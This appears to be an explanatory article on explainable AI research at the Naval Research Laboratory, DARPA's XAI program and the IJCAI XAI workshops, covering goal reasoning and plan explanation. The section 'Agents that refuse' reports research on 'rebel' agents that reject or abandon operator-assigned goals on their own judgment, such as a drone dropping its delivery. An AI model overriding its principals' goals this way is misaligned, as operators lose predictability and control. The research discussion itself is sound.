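# Explainable AI at the Navy Center for Applied Research in AI and the IJCAI workshops

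## The Navy's AI center, David Aha and the DARPA program

Explainable AI (XAI) is the study and design of AI systems that can give users an understandable account of their decisions, strengths and weaknesses, and likely future behavior. Some researchers at the US Naval Research Laboratory (NRL) build autonomous agents, meaning software and robots that choose their own actions, and have had to ask what such an agent should be able to tell the people who depend on it. NRL also evaluated a much larger program run by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds long-range research for the US military. From 2017 to 2021, DARPA paid eleven teams to build explainable systems. David Aha, a computer scientist at NRL, worked on both the agents and the DARPA program, and from 2017 he co-organized workshops on XAI at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence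 (IJCAI). This work addresses what counts as explainable AI, what an agent that changes its own goals must be able to explain, and how to tell whether an explanation has helped.

### The laboratory and the center

The Naval Research Laboratory (NRL) in Washington, DC, dates from 1923 and is the corporate research laboratory of the Navy and Marine Corps, according to *Data at the Edge*, an article from the military electronics association AFCEA. Its Navy Center for Applied Research in Artificial Intelligence (NCARAI) has worked on AI, cognitive science and autonomy since 1981, according to NRL's *Artificial Intelligence* overview.

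The center's mission statement, in the Naval Research Laboratory's *Navy Center for Applied Research in Artificial Intelligence (NCARAI)*, lists four main efforts: intelligent agents, human-machine teaming, machine learning and autonomous systems. Aha described a wide range of projects in these areas in an article for I-DISC, a data and computing institute at Lehigh University. For intelligent agents, the center's researchers built ARCADIA, a software architecture that uses a model of selective attention to determine what an agent should focus on next. In human-machine teaming, they have written cognitive models that predict when an operator will make a mistake, such as losing track of a task after an interruption. The machine learning projects include forecasting marine fog and predicting the magnitude of earthquakes. One autonomy project trained an acoustic sensor, modeled on bat echolocation,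 to classify the terrain around a mobile robot. Aha also lists transparency and interactive explanation among the topics that NCARAI is pursuing and that still need advances.

NCARAI is one of six branches of the Information Technology Division at the Naval Research Laboratory (NRL). The laboratory's *Information Technology* overview describes another branch, Information and Decision Sciences, that works on human factors and on testing and evaluating complex decision systems, subjects also closely related to explanation. When a DARPA document names NRL as evaluator, it refers to the laboratory as a whole, so not all of NRL's work in the program should be credited to NCARAI.

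The Navy is still interested in explainable AI. Defense One (2026) reported in April on a talk by Rachel Riley, head of the Office of Naval Research, a sponsor of the Information Technology Division. Riley said her office was looking for problems that industry "cannot or will not solve", such as building AI whose answers humans, especially commanders, can understand.

### David Aha

Aha finished his doctorate at the University of California, Irvine (UCI) in 1990 and joined NRL in 1992. He led NCARAI's Adaptive Systems section, which works on machine learning and autonomous vehicles, from 2007 to 2019, and has directed the center since. AFCEA still called him director in an article from Captain Jesse Black's time in command of NRL, between 2023 and 2025.

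Aha launched the UCI repository, a widely used public collection of datasets for testing and comparing learning algorithms. His early research was largely on case-based reasoning. Aha (1998), in *The Omnipresence of Case-Based Reasoning in Science and Application*, presented it as an increasingly popular way to design expert systems, programs meant to reproduce a specialist's judgment. A case-based system stores past problems with their solutions. When a new problem arrives, the system retrieves the most similar old one, reuses its solution, revises it where it does not fit, and retains the result for next time. Aha classed the approach as "lazy" problem solving because the system does almost no work until someone poses a question. The system can also help explain an answer by showing the user the earlier case it was based on, so that the user can judge whether the two cases really are alike.

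Aha's later research turned to goal reasoning, an agent's ability to monitor, change, drop or add its own goals while it acts. Aha (2018), in *Goal Reasoning*, gave the example of the United States, which pursued peace with the Axis powers before December 7, 1941, but not afterward. The country had changed its goal, which is a bigger change than adopting a new plan for the same goal. NCARAI researchers have applied goal reasoning to satellites, simulated aircraft, underwater vehicles and disaster relief. One reason this work is relevant to explanation research is that operators will want to know why a vehicle is doing something other than what they sent it to do.

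Aha also led or co-led the evaluation teams for four DARPA programs, including XAI, and for one Office of Naval Research program.

### Why explanation became a problem again

Early AI systems were mostly logical and symbolic. Programmers wrote down facts and rules, and the program chained them together to reach a conclusion. Such a program could print a trace of its inference steps, and researchers built explanations on top of that. In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha (2019) give two reasons why this was not enough. The systems were too brittle for the complexities of the real world, and the traces fell short of what users needed to comprehend a result, because a summary of a system's inner workings does not by itself explain the result. A trace contains the reasons for a conclusion without picking them out, and it offers little help in understanding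 why the program did not reach a different one.

The methods that then overtook symbolic AI performed well but were more opaque. Support vector machines, random forests, reinforcement learning and deep neural networks all build their own internal models from data. The older systems at least had steps to show. In a deep network, the counterpart of a trace is a very long list of numbers passing between artificial neurons, with no rule that a person wrote or could read. Researchers working on the newer systems therefore had to construct something explainable before they could consider whether users found it helpful.

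Access to the workings of symbolic AI systems did not, by itself, give users what they needed. If that is right, a technique that lets engineers fully understand a deep network might still not help an intelligence analyst or a drone operator.

### DARPA's definition and its program

According to Gunning and Aha, DARPA defines an explainable system as one that can give its user the reasons for a decision, show where it does well and badly, and let the user anticipate what it will do later. They add that the agency deliberately chose "explainable" over "interpretable", "comprehensible" or "transparent" to signal an interest in effective explanations and the human psychology behind them.

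The first clause of the definition covers what most people think of when they hear "explainable AI", a reason for a single decision. The other two concern the system as a whole, including decisions it has not made yet. David Gunning, who ran the program at DARPA, expressed the same demands as questions a user might have, including "When do you fail?" and "When can I trust you?". He meant an end user, someone who acts on what the system recommends or does, rather than the engineer who built it. His questions also included how to correct an error, though DARPA was more tentative about that. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016), a briefing for prospective bidders, qualifies the aim of conveying how to correct the system's mistakes with the word "perhaps" and lists correctability as extra credit among the measures of success.

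That briefing took place on August 11, 2016, and followed the outline of DARPA's formal call for proposals. DARPA had formulated the program the year before, according to the retrospective *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program* (Gunning, Vorm et al., 2021), whose second author, Eric Vorm, worked at NRL. In the call, DARPA anticipated eight to twelve developer teams, each receiving roughly $800,000 to $2 million a year. Every team had to pair a machine learning group with a human-computer interaction group, because each had to deliver both an explainable model, which makes the decisions, and an explanation interface, which presents the reasons to the user.

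Work began in May 2017 and ran for four years, with a first phase of 18 months and a second of 30. Eleven developer teams took part. Gunning (2017), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, an update from that November, lists their lead institutions:

| Problem area | Lead institutions |
|---|---|
| Data analytics only | SRI International, Raytheon BBN, UT Dallas, Texas A&M, Rutgers |
| Autonomy only | Oregon State, PARC, Carnegie Mellon |
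| Both | UC Berkeley, Charles River Analytics, UCLA |

A twelfth team, at the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC), reviewed work on explanation in the philosophy of science and psychology, developed a model of how people come to understand a complex system, and advised the other teams on how to measure that understanding. It built no AI system. NRL was the independent government evaluator and, with IHMC's help, prepared the framework that the developer teams used to design their first experiments with users. NRL was independent of the developers but worked closely with the sponsor. Aha and Gunning wrote the program's main mid-term account together, so it is best read as an insiders' description.

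The two problem areas in the table correspond to two military jobs and two branches of machine learning. In data analytics, an intelligence analyst searches large amounts of video, images and text for items of interest. A system trained on labeled examples (supervised learning) flags some of them, such as a clip of two trucks loading cargo, and explains why. Such systems raise many false alarms, so the analyst has to decide which flags to report and which to discard. In autonomy, an operator directs a drone or another autonomous system through a series of missions. The system has learned what to do in each situation by trial and error in simulation (reinforcement learning), and it explains its behavior in a review after the missions. The operator then decides which tasks to give it next time. Here DARPA wanted explanations of high-level choices that would be meaningful to an operator, not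 of low-level motor control.

The operator's job is harder to support than the analyst's. An analyst can often check a flagged clip by looking at it, but an operator deciding what to delegate has to predict how the system will behave in conditions that may differ from any it has operated in before. An explanation of the last mission helps only to the extent that it also applies to the next one.

### Three ways to build an explainable model

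DARPA sorted the technical possibilities into three strategies. One of them, deep explanation, modifies or adds to a neural network so that it learns features people can recognize or produces explanations alongside its answers. Gunning's 2017 update illustrates this with a photograph of a bird. One network analyzes the picture, and another generates a sentence identifying the bird as a downy woodpecker because it is black and white with a red spot on its crown. Gunning and Aha note that a second network of this kind can generate explanations without explicitly identifying the features the first one used. The red spot may therefore have played no part in the classification, even if it is a good reason to call the bird a downy woodpecker.

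Developers can avoid this problem by using interpretable models, which people can read directly. A Bayesian rule list is one of the early examples that Gunning and Aha cite. The algorithm learns a short sequence of if-then rules from the data, each with a probability. With invented numbers, a list for flagging vehicles might read: if the truck stopped at the depot at night, the chance that it is of interest is 70 percent; otherwise, if it traveled in a convoy, 40 percent; otherwise, 5 percent. To explain a decision, the system shows the first rule that applied, which is the same rule the model used to make the decision. It is unclear whether a list short enough to read can work when the input is raw video.

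Model induction explains a system without changing it. The developer varies the inputs, records how the outputs change, and fits a simpler, explainable model to the results. In a version of this method, researchers at Charles River Analytics systematically included or removed concepts that a user would recognize and built a causal model of the effect on the system's output. If a pedestrian detector stops reporting people when their legs are out of view, for instance, the user learns something about when it will fail. The team called its target a "grey box" because it also probed the network's internal representation. Pure model induction needs only inputs and outputs, so it works on any model. The drawback is that the explanation describes an approximation of the system, which may be good where the developer ran many experiments and poor elsewhere, and the user has no easy way to tell which.

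The strategies overlapped. DARPA listed the Rutgers team's method as model induction, but it explained a verdict such as "this face is angry" by selecting training examples that the face resembled and others that it did not. This approach is similar to that of the case-based systems Aha had worked on twenty years earlier.

### The assumed trade-off

All three strategies were based on the assumption that accuracy and explainability conflict. Gunning and Aha wrote that there "seems to be an inherent tension" between the two, and that often the best-performing methods, such as deep learning, are the least explainable, while the most explainable, such as decision trees, are the least accurate. The program aimed to make models more explainable while keeping their performance high.

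DARPA presented the idea in a graph that appeared in the 2016 briefing, the 2017 update and the 2019 article. It plots performance against explainability, with neural networks high on performance and low on explainability, and decision trees the reverse. The graph is a sketch. The briefing slides label the explainability axis "(notional)", and the article calls the whole graph notional. Nobody had measured where the methods belonged on it, and there was no simple way to do so, because by the program's own reasoning the only real test of an explanation is how much it helps a person, and those experiments had not yet begun.

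The assumption matters because it justifies the harder half of the research. Where a rule list predicts as well as a neural network, there is little reason to build a complex system to explain the network, because one can use the list instead. How often this happens depends on the task, and a single curve for all tasks hides that variation. Aha later gave similar advice on choosing a method in an interview with AFCEA. He would expect to need a deep network in some role for sonar, imagery or voice. For other kinds of data, he said, "I may be better off using some more traditional techniques", and he named decision trees and rule induction.

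## What the IJCAI workshops counted as explainable AI

DARPA's program focused on learned models that people could not interpret. The IJCAI workshops that Aha co-organized in the same years also covered other systems, including planners and expert systems in which an engineer could look up every rule.

### The 2018 definition

The second workshop met in Stockholm in July 2018, and its call for papers has the clearest early account of what the organizers meant by XAI. Magazzeni (2018) circulated the call, *IJCAI Workshop on Explainable AI (XAI-18)*, for himself and co-organizers Aha, Trevor Darrell of UC Berkeley and Patrick Doherty of Linköping University. They described XAI systems as having explanation processes that help users understand how the systems decide and what models they rely on, "with the intent of improving the user's performance on a related task".

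Under that definition, a system that offers a reassuring but invented reason does not count as explainable, even if its user works faster, because the reason gives no insight into the system's decisions. A complete printout of the system's computations may contain every reason for a decision, but it does not count unless someone designed it to help a user do a job. The definition requires only the intent to help, so a system whose explanations helped nobody would still qualify. The organizers listed the measurement of explanation quality among their open questions.

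They also wrote that the models could be "learned and/or hand-coded". DARPA's three strategies all dealt with models learned from data. The workshop organizers agreed that reliance on such models had made the problem more urgent, but they also asked for work on symbolic logic and listed planning, cognitive architectures and goal reasoning among their topics. The next year's call, Miller's *CFP* (2019), said more bluntly that people need explanations however the model was made, even by hand.

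IJCAI placed the 2018 workshop in a three-day "federation" with three others, according to IJCAI's *Workshops* page for that year. The others covered fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning, human interpretability in machine learning, and interpretable deep learning. Magazzeni and his co-organizers shared the other organizers' interest in technical methods but said they would focus on "agent explanation problems, motivated by human-machine teaming needs". That focus suited both Aha's center, NCARAI, which works on agents and human-machine teaming, and Magazzeni, who worked on planning.

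### Testing the boundary with a delivery drone

The organizers' main example was a delivery drone that explains to a remote operator why it is operating normally and in which situations it will deviate, for instance to avoid leaving a fragile package somewhere unsafe. The operator can then manage a set of drones better.

Suppose the drone follows an engineer's rule never to release a fragile package on ground that slopes more than ten degrees. The rule is transparent, and DARPA's teams would have had no learned model to work on. The case still falls within the workshop's scope because the operator has never read the rule and, with a dozen drones in the air, needs to know which deliveries are likely to fail.

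If a neural network that scores landing spots from camera images replaced the rule, a developer could highlight the pixels that led to a low score, a typical contribution to research on interpretable deep learning. Under the 2018 definition, the highlighting counts as explainable AI only if the developer meant it to help the operator with the job. It also leaves out much of what the operator wants to know, such as what the drone will do with the package now and which other addresses will cause the same trouble. If residents complain that the drones turn back more often in poor neighborhoods, their complaint is a topic for the fairness workshop, and a good explanation of each flight might not reveal the pattern.

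The 2019 call uses the same drone example, but the drone now explains why it is operating normally or why it has suspended its behavior. It no longer forecasts when it will deviate, which brings the example closer to explaining a single decision. In another respect, Miller and his co-organizers used a broader definition than their predecessors, counting "making decisions that are more intuitive to people" as a method of XAI alongside generating explanations. For example, a drone might always circle twice before it gives up on a delivery, so that any operator can see what is coming. Such a drone has no explanation process, so it falls outside the 2018 definition, but the 2019 definition includes it.

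### From Melbourne to Bremen

The workshop has had nine editions on the IJCAI calendar:

| Edition | Date and place | Organizers |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | August 20, Melbourne | Aha, Darrell and four others |
| 2018 | July, Stockholm | Aha, Darrell, Doherty, Magazzeni |
| 2019 | August 11, Macau | Miller, Weber, Aha, Magazzeni |
| 2020 | January 8, 2021, online | Miller, Weber, Aha, Magazzeni, Amir |
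| 2022 | July, Vienna | Miller, Weber, Amir |
| 2023 | August 21, Macau | Amir, Miller, Baier |
| 2024 | August 5, Jeju; August 15, online | Miller, Vered, Huber, Baier |
| 2025 | August 17, Montreal | Baier, Huber, Vered, Sreedharan, Weitz, Vasileiou |
| 2026 | August 15–16, Bremen | Baier, Huber, Sreedharan, Weitz, Vasileiou |

The explainable AI workshop began as one of 39 workshops on IJCAI's 2017 schedule. Miller, Weber and Magazzeni report in *Report on the 2019 International Joint Conferences on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) that the 2019 workshop was the largest at the conference, with over 160 registered attendees, an invited talk and 23 oral presentations. The 2020 workshop was postponed to January 2021, when the organizers ran it online in two sessions, one for the Americas and one for Europe, with 18 papers in total.

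That was the last edition Aha organized. IJCAI's *Workshops* page for August 2021 has 38 entries and no XAI workshop. Aha co-organized a different workshop that summer, on combining deep learning with case-based reasoning. When the XAI workshop returned in Vienna, IJCAI's *Accepted Workshops* page listed its organizers as Tim Miller of the University of Melbourne, Rosina Weber of Drexel University and Ofra Amir of the Technion.

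Aha was still involved in the subject in February 2021, when he chaired several sessions of a workshop on explainable agency at the conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). Explainable agency is the ability of an autonomous agent to explain its own choices. Eric Vorm of NRL sat on a panel at the workshop and Miller gave an invited talk, according to the program on AAAI's *Explainable Agency in Artificial Intelligence Workshop* page.

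The IJCAI series continued without NRL among its organizers. Laura Spillner presented a paper at the 2023 workshop in Macau, according to the University of Bremen's *Laura Spillner and Rachel Ringe present at IJCAI 2023*. For 2024, the organizers counted 37 submissions, 25 accepted papers and more than 100 people registered for the day in Jeju. That is fewer than in 2019, although 12 of the papers had moved to a separate online day. IJCAI scheduled the 2026 workshop for two full days.

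### Agents become one track among several

The 2025 IJCAI Workshop on XAI invited papers to a general track and the same three special tracks as the year before. The human-centered track covered how people respond to explanations, including whether they come to trust a machine too readily. It also included some topics that the fairness workshop might have covered in 2018, such as how someone can contest an automated decision. The track on interpretable machine learning covered the inner workings of models, especially whether an explanation is faithful to the model it describes.

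The remaining track covered explainable sequential decision-making by agents. The organizers wanted work on systems that pursue goals through a series of decisions in some environment. They contrasted this with the large literature on black-box models, which mostly explains how a single input leads to a single output. They wrote that intelligent behavior "extends over time and needs to be explained and understood as such".

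Aha and his co-organizers could have written that sentence in 2018, but the workshop's declared focus then was agent explanation, and neighboring workshops covered interpretable machine learning. By 2024 the workshop gave the two topics equal weight. The papers seem to have shifted further away from agents than the calls for papers did. Judging by their titles, about half of the 18 papers at the 2020 workshop concerned agents that plan, search or act over time, compared with three of the 14 on the 2025 program. One year's submissions could easily change numbers this small, but they fit the organizers' impression that most existing work was on single predictions.

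### The inmates and the asylum

A definition based on the user's needs depends on knowing what those needs are. In a paper for the first workshop, Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017) of the University of Melbourne argued that people in XAI mostly did not know. *Explainable AI: Beware of Inmates Running the Asylum* takes its subtitle from a book by Alan Cooper, who blamed bad software on programmers designing for themselves. The three researchers thought people in XAI were about to repeat the mistake by trusting their own sense of a good explanation and ignoring what philosophers, psychologists and cognitive scientists already knew.

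Perhaps the most important result from those fields, in their view, is that "why" questions are contrastive. Someone who asks why a thing happened usually has an alternative in mind. "Because he was hot" explains why Mr. Jones opened the window, but not why he opened it instead of turning on the air conditioner. An operator who asks why a drone left a package in the yard may mean "and not on the porch" or "and not back at the depot", and these need different answers. It may be hard for a system to identify the alternative the user has in mind. Once it has, it only needs to explain the difference between the two cases, which is easier than explaining everything that led to the outcome.

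Miller and colleagues tested their suspicion on the workshop's reading list as it stood on May 16, 2017. The organizers had asked people to send in related papers, but Miller and colleagues had sent none, so they could not have shaped the list to suit their argument. Its 23 entries ranged from a 1991 article on explainable expert systems to new work on deep networks, and included work on case-based reasoning and robots that narrate their journeys. Miller and colleagues excluded one entry, a survey of the psychology of explanation, because it belonged to the literature they wanted AI researchers to read. They judged 17 of the other 22 to be about XAI.

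They gave each paper a score from 0 to 2 for its use of social science. A paper earned a 1 if it cited research on how humans explain things that rested on behavioral experiments and had either appeared outside computer science or added to the understanding of explanation beyond AI. It earned a 2 if it also described an algorithm for generating explanations that its authors had derived from such research. A separate score of 0 or 1 recorded whether the authors had evaluated their work with data from human behavioral studies. The 17 papers came out as follows:

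| Criterion | 0 | 1 | 2 | Unclear or not applicable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use of social science | 11 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Evaluation with human data | 10 | 4 | – | 3 |

No paper on the topic both drew on social science and reported a human evaluation. The four with human evaluations, one of them co-written by Darrell, all scored 0 for social science. Of the five that drew on social science, two were a survey and a position paper, which had nothing to evaluate. The only paper to score 2 for social science was the survey, a 2005 article on explanation in case-based reasoning, Aha's old field. Even that score looks generous, since the criterion calls for an algorithm.

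Miller and colleagues called their survey lightweight and meant it only as an illustration. One score was unclear because they could not find one of the cited works. They also acknowledged that a 0 did not reflect a paper's quality. Marco Ribeiro and his co-authors received a 0 for a method of explaining classifiers that Miller and colleagues thought remarkable, and Ribeiro's team had learned how people judge explanations by running its own experiments. Miller and colleagues did not want every XAI paper to include a human study, since simpler tests can be enough for early work.

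Citations are also only a rough guide to influence, and the people who scored the papers were the ones making the argument. Seventeen papers are too few to estimate how common the problem was across the field, but they do show that the work this community recommended to newcomers seldom combined a theory of human explanation with a test on humans.

### How later programs responded

Miller joined the organizers in 2019 and became the workshop's main contact. The call he sent out that year added several topics to the 2018 list, including the psychological and philosophical foundations of explanation and the evaluation of XAI. It also criticized AI researchers for demonstrating their successes with measures of accuracy, which don't show whether users understood the decisions.

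User studies then became easier to find on the program. In 2020, Courtney Ford, Eoin Kenny and Mark Keane presented experiments on whether examples help people debug an image classifier, according to the schedule of the IJCAI Workshop on XAI. For the 2022 workshop, IRLab (2022), a research group at the University of Amsterdam, announced a paper on explaining poor-quality electrocardiograms to the people who use them.

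In *The IJCAI 2024 Workshop on Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) is a wrap!*, Miller and three co-organizers remembered the 2017 presentations as mostly about algorithms for highlighting important features, with "very few (if any?)" human studies and little thought about whether anyone would understand the output. By 2024 they saw researchers designing systems with the people affected and thinking hard about what their evaluations meant. They also noticed less interest in methods related to DARPA's model induction that rate each input by altering it and watching the output, because researchers had found them prone to error and instability. Counterfactual explanations, which tell a user what would have had to be different for another outcome, were still doing well in human studies, as one would expect if people's questions are contrastive.

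Miller was judging progress on his own complaint, and the organizers gave no count to compare with the one from 2017. The programs did change, but nobody involved has measured by how much. Miller had returned to the question in a keynote at the 2022 conference. AIhub's *What's coming up at IJCAI-ECAI 2022?* (2022) listed the talk under a title beginning "Are the inmates still running the asylum?"

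### People in common with DARPA

Aha led the evaluation of DARPA's program and co-organized the first four workshops. Darrell co-organized the first two while leading Berkeley's team in the program. Aha and Weber hosted the Americas session of the 2020 workshop, where all three invited speakers came from DARPA-funded teams. Alan Fern of Oregon State gave a talk called "Don't Get Fooled by Explanations", and Vibhav Gogate of UT Dallas spoke about a kind of interpretable model. Shane Mueller of Michigan Technological University, a member of IHMC's advisory team, described how physicians explain a changed diagnosis.

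The overlap gave DARPA's researchers an audience and the workshop speakers. It is less clear whether either side changed the other's idea of XAI. DARPA had settled its definition and required every team to include specialists in human-computer interaction a year before the Melbourne workshop, so neither decision could have come from the workshops. It is more plausible that DARPA influenced the workshops. Miller and colleagues cited DARPA's call for proposals as a sign that explainable AI was back in favor, and they endorsed the agency's plans for human evaluation. The 2018 workshop's topics included after-action reporting and surveillance imagery, which are close to the two military jobs DARPA had in mind.

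The organizers of that workshop also wanted work on hand-coded models and goal reasoning, which DARPA's program did not cover. Of the roughly forty members of the 2020 program committee, only two worked at NRL and four at universities that took part in the DARPA program. The workshop series was still running in 2026, five years after DARPA's funding ended.

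## How an agent that changes its goals explains itself

Researchers at NCARAI have worked on goal reasoning since at least 2010, mostly as a way to control unmanned vehicles. Aha thinks it is useful when the human operator is out of reach for part of a mission and nobody can specify in advance which goal the agent should pursue in every situation. Underwater vehicles are a good example. They can be out of contact for weeks, their sonar gives them only a rough picture of their surroundings, and they may encounter fishing nets, mines or other vehicles.

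These conditions also make explanation difficult, because the operator was not there when the goal changed, did not see what the agent detected, and may learn of the change only when the vehicle returns without the data it was sent to collect.

### From a surprise to a new goal

The center's first model of this process was goal-driven autonomy, which Matthew Molineaux, Matthew Klenk and Aha described in 2010. The operator gives the agent a goal, and a planner works out a sequence of actions. For each action the planner also records an expectation, meaning the state the world should be in once the agent has acted. Suppose an underwater vehicle is surveying a harbor floor and expects to cover 100 meters in the next few minutes. While it carries out the plan, the agent repeats four steps:

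1. **Discrepancy detection.** The agent compares what it observes with what it expected. It has covered only 20 meters.
2. **Explanation generation.** It looks for a cause that would account for the mismatch, such as a strong current or a net around the propeller.
3. **Goal formulation.** It forms a goal that suits the presumed cause. For a net, the goal might be to get free. For a current, it might be to wait until the tide turns.
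4. **Goal management.** It decides which of its pending goals to pursue now. It might suspend the survey, or drop it.

The planner then makes a plan for the chosen goal, and the cycle starts again. Aha borrows a notation for the overall process from Michael Cox, another goal reasoning researcher: β(s, g) → g′. The function β takes the current state s and goal g and returns a goal g′, which may be the same as g. If designers could write out the right goal for every state, the agent could look it up and would not need to reason about goals.

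The new goal depends heavily on the presumed cause. If a vehicle wrongly identifies a net as the cause, it will waste time trying to escape from a net that isn't there.

### Two meanings of "explanation"

In this cycle, the agent generates an explanation for its own use, and no person needs to see it. Molineaux and Aha later built a method for this step based on abduction, which is reasoning from an observation to something that would explain it. Their agent searches through possible causes, within limits that keep the search manageable. It may conclude that it was wrong about the initial situation or about how another agent behaves.

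An operator who asks why the vehicle stopped surveying needs to know the presumed cause, but also what goal it led to, why that goal took priority, and what will happen to the survey.

NCARAI researchers used the same word for both, so the two are easy to confuse. Vattam and Aha, with colleagues at the company Knexus Research, designed an "autonomous squad member" to assist soldiers on a surveillance mission. Its components included explanation generation, language processing and the recognition of other people's plans. But Aha and others reviewed such agents in 2018 and noted that none explicitly explained its behavior to human teammates.

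### Explainable agency

In *Explainable Agency for Intelligent Autonomous Systems*, Langley, Meadows and colleagues (2017) set out what an agent would need to explain itself, an ability they called explainable agency. One of their examples is a military robot that abandons a high-priority goal for another and has to justify this to its commander. They had in mind an agent that works with little or no human contact and then answers questions in a debriefing. They thought this was much harder than explaining individual choices as they arise.

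They required four abilities:

- The agent can explain how it planned, including the alternatives it considered, what it expected from each, and why it chose as it did.
- It can report what it actually did, in more or less detail as needed, and relate its actions to its goals and inferences.
- It can explain how events departed from the plan and how it adapted. On request, it can also suggest what would have been better in hindsight or describe what it would have done in other circumstances.
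- It can put all this in terms of beliefs, goals and activities that people find familiar.

Langley and his co-authors wanted the agent to explain itself using an episodic memory, a record of the states it encountered, the options it weighed and the anomalies that made it revise its plans. It would also need a way to search that memory to answer questions. They knew of no system with all four abilities, though they thought much of the technology already existed. Goal-driven autonomy provides some of the material for an explanation, since the agent has to identify a mismatch and a presumed cause before it changes its goal, but the agent must also store both.

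### Two models of the same task

An agent with a perfect memory could give a correct account that still confuses its listener. Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University offered a way to analyze this problem in his talk *Explicability and Explanations in Human-Aware AI Agents* for the 2017 workshop. The agent plans with its own model of the task, M, while the person judges the plan by Mh, the person's idea of how the agent works. When the two models differ, a sensible plan can look foolish. The agent can then do what the person expects based on Mh, even if that means following a worse plan, or it can explain its plan to bring Mh closer to M.

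*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) turned the second option into a search problem. A model consists of the starting situation, the goal, and the available actions with their requirements, effects and costs. The agent's plan has the lowest total cost in the agent's own model, M. The plan needs explaining if another plan has a lower cost in the human's model, Mh, and an explanation is complete if it changes Mh so that no plan has a lower cost than the agent's.

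Their example is the Fetch, a wheeled robot with an arm, which has to carry a block from one place to another. It must tuck in its arm and crouch before it moves, or it may topple over. The person doesn't know this. If each action costs 1, the costs are as follows:

| Model | Pick up, tuck, move, put down | Pick up, move, put down |
|---|---|---|
| The robot's model, M | 4 | impossible |
| The person's model, Mh, before the explanation | 4 | 3 |
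| Mh after the explanation | 4 | impossible |

To the person, the robot seems to waste one action. The shortest complete explanation is a single fact, that the robot can move only with its arm tucked. Once the person knows this, they can see that the three-action plan won't work and that the robot's plan is the shortest one that will.

However, a short explanation can stop working when the person learns more. In the robot's model, moving also requires a lowered torso, and tucking the arm lowers the torso automatically. If the person later learns that the torso must be lowered, but not that tucking the arm lowers it, the robot's plan looks as if it should fail. Explaining the effect of tucking as well would have prevented this. Chakraborti and colleagues call an explanation monotonic if no further correction to Mh can invalidate it. The robot could also list every difference between the two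 models, which is easy to compute but may be far too much for anyone to absorb.

They assumed that the robot already knows Mh and that the person can plan as well as the robot can. Neither is likely in practice, and the first is a big assumption because a robot's designers tend not to know what a person believes about it. Their preliminary evaluation measured how efficiently the algorithms produced explanations for randomly generated planning problems, but did not test whether people understood the explanations.

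The goal is part of the model, so the theory also covers an agent that has changed its goal. Once the agent tells the person its new goal, the plan becomes the optimal way to achieve that goal, and the explanation is complete by the definition above. If the person also wants to know why the goal changed, the agent has to refer to the mismatch and its presumed cause, which are part of its history but not of its current model.

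### Agents that refuse

Aha gave an invited talk at ICAPS's *EXplainable AI Planning* workshop in Delft in June 2018. In the abstract on the workshop's page, he wrote that DARPA's program, given its focus on machine learning, "could have been called XML rather than XAI". He still thought the program was useful to planning researchers because it was making people in AI aware that they needed to work with social scientists.

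The program that morning also included *Explaining Rebel Behavior in Goal Reasoning Agents*, a paper on goal changes by Dannenhauer and Floyd, from NRL and Knexus, with Aha and his IJCAI co-organizer, Daniele Magazzeni. The paper starts from the idea of a rebel agent, which Aha and Coman (2017) had defined as an AI agent that can object to or reject the goals or courses of action that others assign it, or challenge others' behavior. The researchers had helpful refusals in mind. For instance, a robot helping someone move a box might see a hazard behind the person and stop.

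That robot rebels because it has information the person lacks. Dannenhauer and colleagues list five other reasons. Two teammates may have given the agent conflicting tasks. The goal may be unethical, impossible with the available resources, or against a standing rule, such as a ban on deliveries outside a safe area. Or the agent may be unable to meet a deadline without driving or flying dangerously.

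Each of these could be a good reason to refuse, but refusals make the agent harder to predict. An operator who knows an agent can change its goals may also suspect a change whenever the agent does something odd. The researchers illustrate this with a delivery drone whose operator can't see the area where it is flying.

In one scenario, the drone takes a detour around a lake because it treats flying over water as dangerous, which the operator doesn't know. The drone's goal has not changed, and it has no information that the detour goes against the operator's wishes. The operator might ask whether the drone was pursuing another goal, whether its route was the most efficient, and why it didn't fly over the water. In Kambhampati's terms, M and Mh disagree about one cost, and only the answer to the last question resolves that disagreement. The researchers have the drone answer yes to the question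 about efficiency, "given my preferences", which is true but isn't much help to an operator who doesn't know those preferences.

In another scenario, the operator knows that the drone avoids water. A fire blocks its way, so it turns around and circles the lake in the other direction. After delivering the package, it is low on fuel, so it flies home straight across the water. From a distance, the drone could appear to have picked up a second package near the fire and delivered that too. To correct this impression, it has to mention the fire and the fuel, and reveal that it gives getting home priority over avoiding water.

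Only the final scenario involves a new goal. The drone sees a serious car crash, abandons the delivery, and airlifts the driver to a hospital, which the researchers admit may be beyond current drones. The operator will want to know why the drone put the driver first and why it didn't deliver the package afterward. It didn't make the delivery because carrying the driver used up too much fuel.

To answer such questions, the agent may have to work backward through the goal reasoning cycle. If someone asks why it adopted a new goal, it might cite an obstacle, then the failed action that revealed it, then its reason for choosing a plan that included that action. The agent could record every stage, but after thousands of actions and several changes of goal, this record could become very large, especially if it includes the plans the agent rejected. It could instead reconstruct its reasons when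 asked, but then the answer might take too long. Dannenhauer and his co-authors leave this choice open. They also worry that an operator may stop using a puzzling robot instead of asking the dozens of questions needed to understand it.

An agent that refuses a goal outright should show that it found no acceptable way to achieve it. For this, the researchers drew on Fox, Long and Magazzeni's *Explainable Planning* (2017), which answers "why" questions by replanning. If a user asks why a particular rover has to collect a rock sample, the system plans again without that action. If the new plan takes longer, the system can give that as the reason. If the planner finds no plan, it can report that too, although failing to find a plan does not prove that none exists. An operator could use the same method to look for a plan the agent had missed.

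The paper is a research agenda. Its authors built no explanation system, wrote the drone's answers themselves, and did not test them on operators. They knew of no earlier planning agent that could both reject a goal and explain why. Boggs, Dannenhauer and colleagues (2018) did implement the rebellion itself in MIDCA, an existing agent architecture, for goals whose results would be partly desirable and partly undesirable. *Learning from Exploration* (Dannenhauer, Floyd and colleagues, 2018) concerns an agent with a more basic problem. It is in an unfamiliar environment and does not yet know when it can perform its own actions, so it could hardly tell an operator why one of them was impossible.

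### A robot that adapts to its operator's trust

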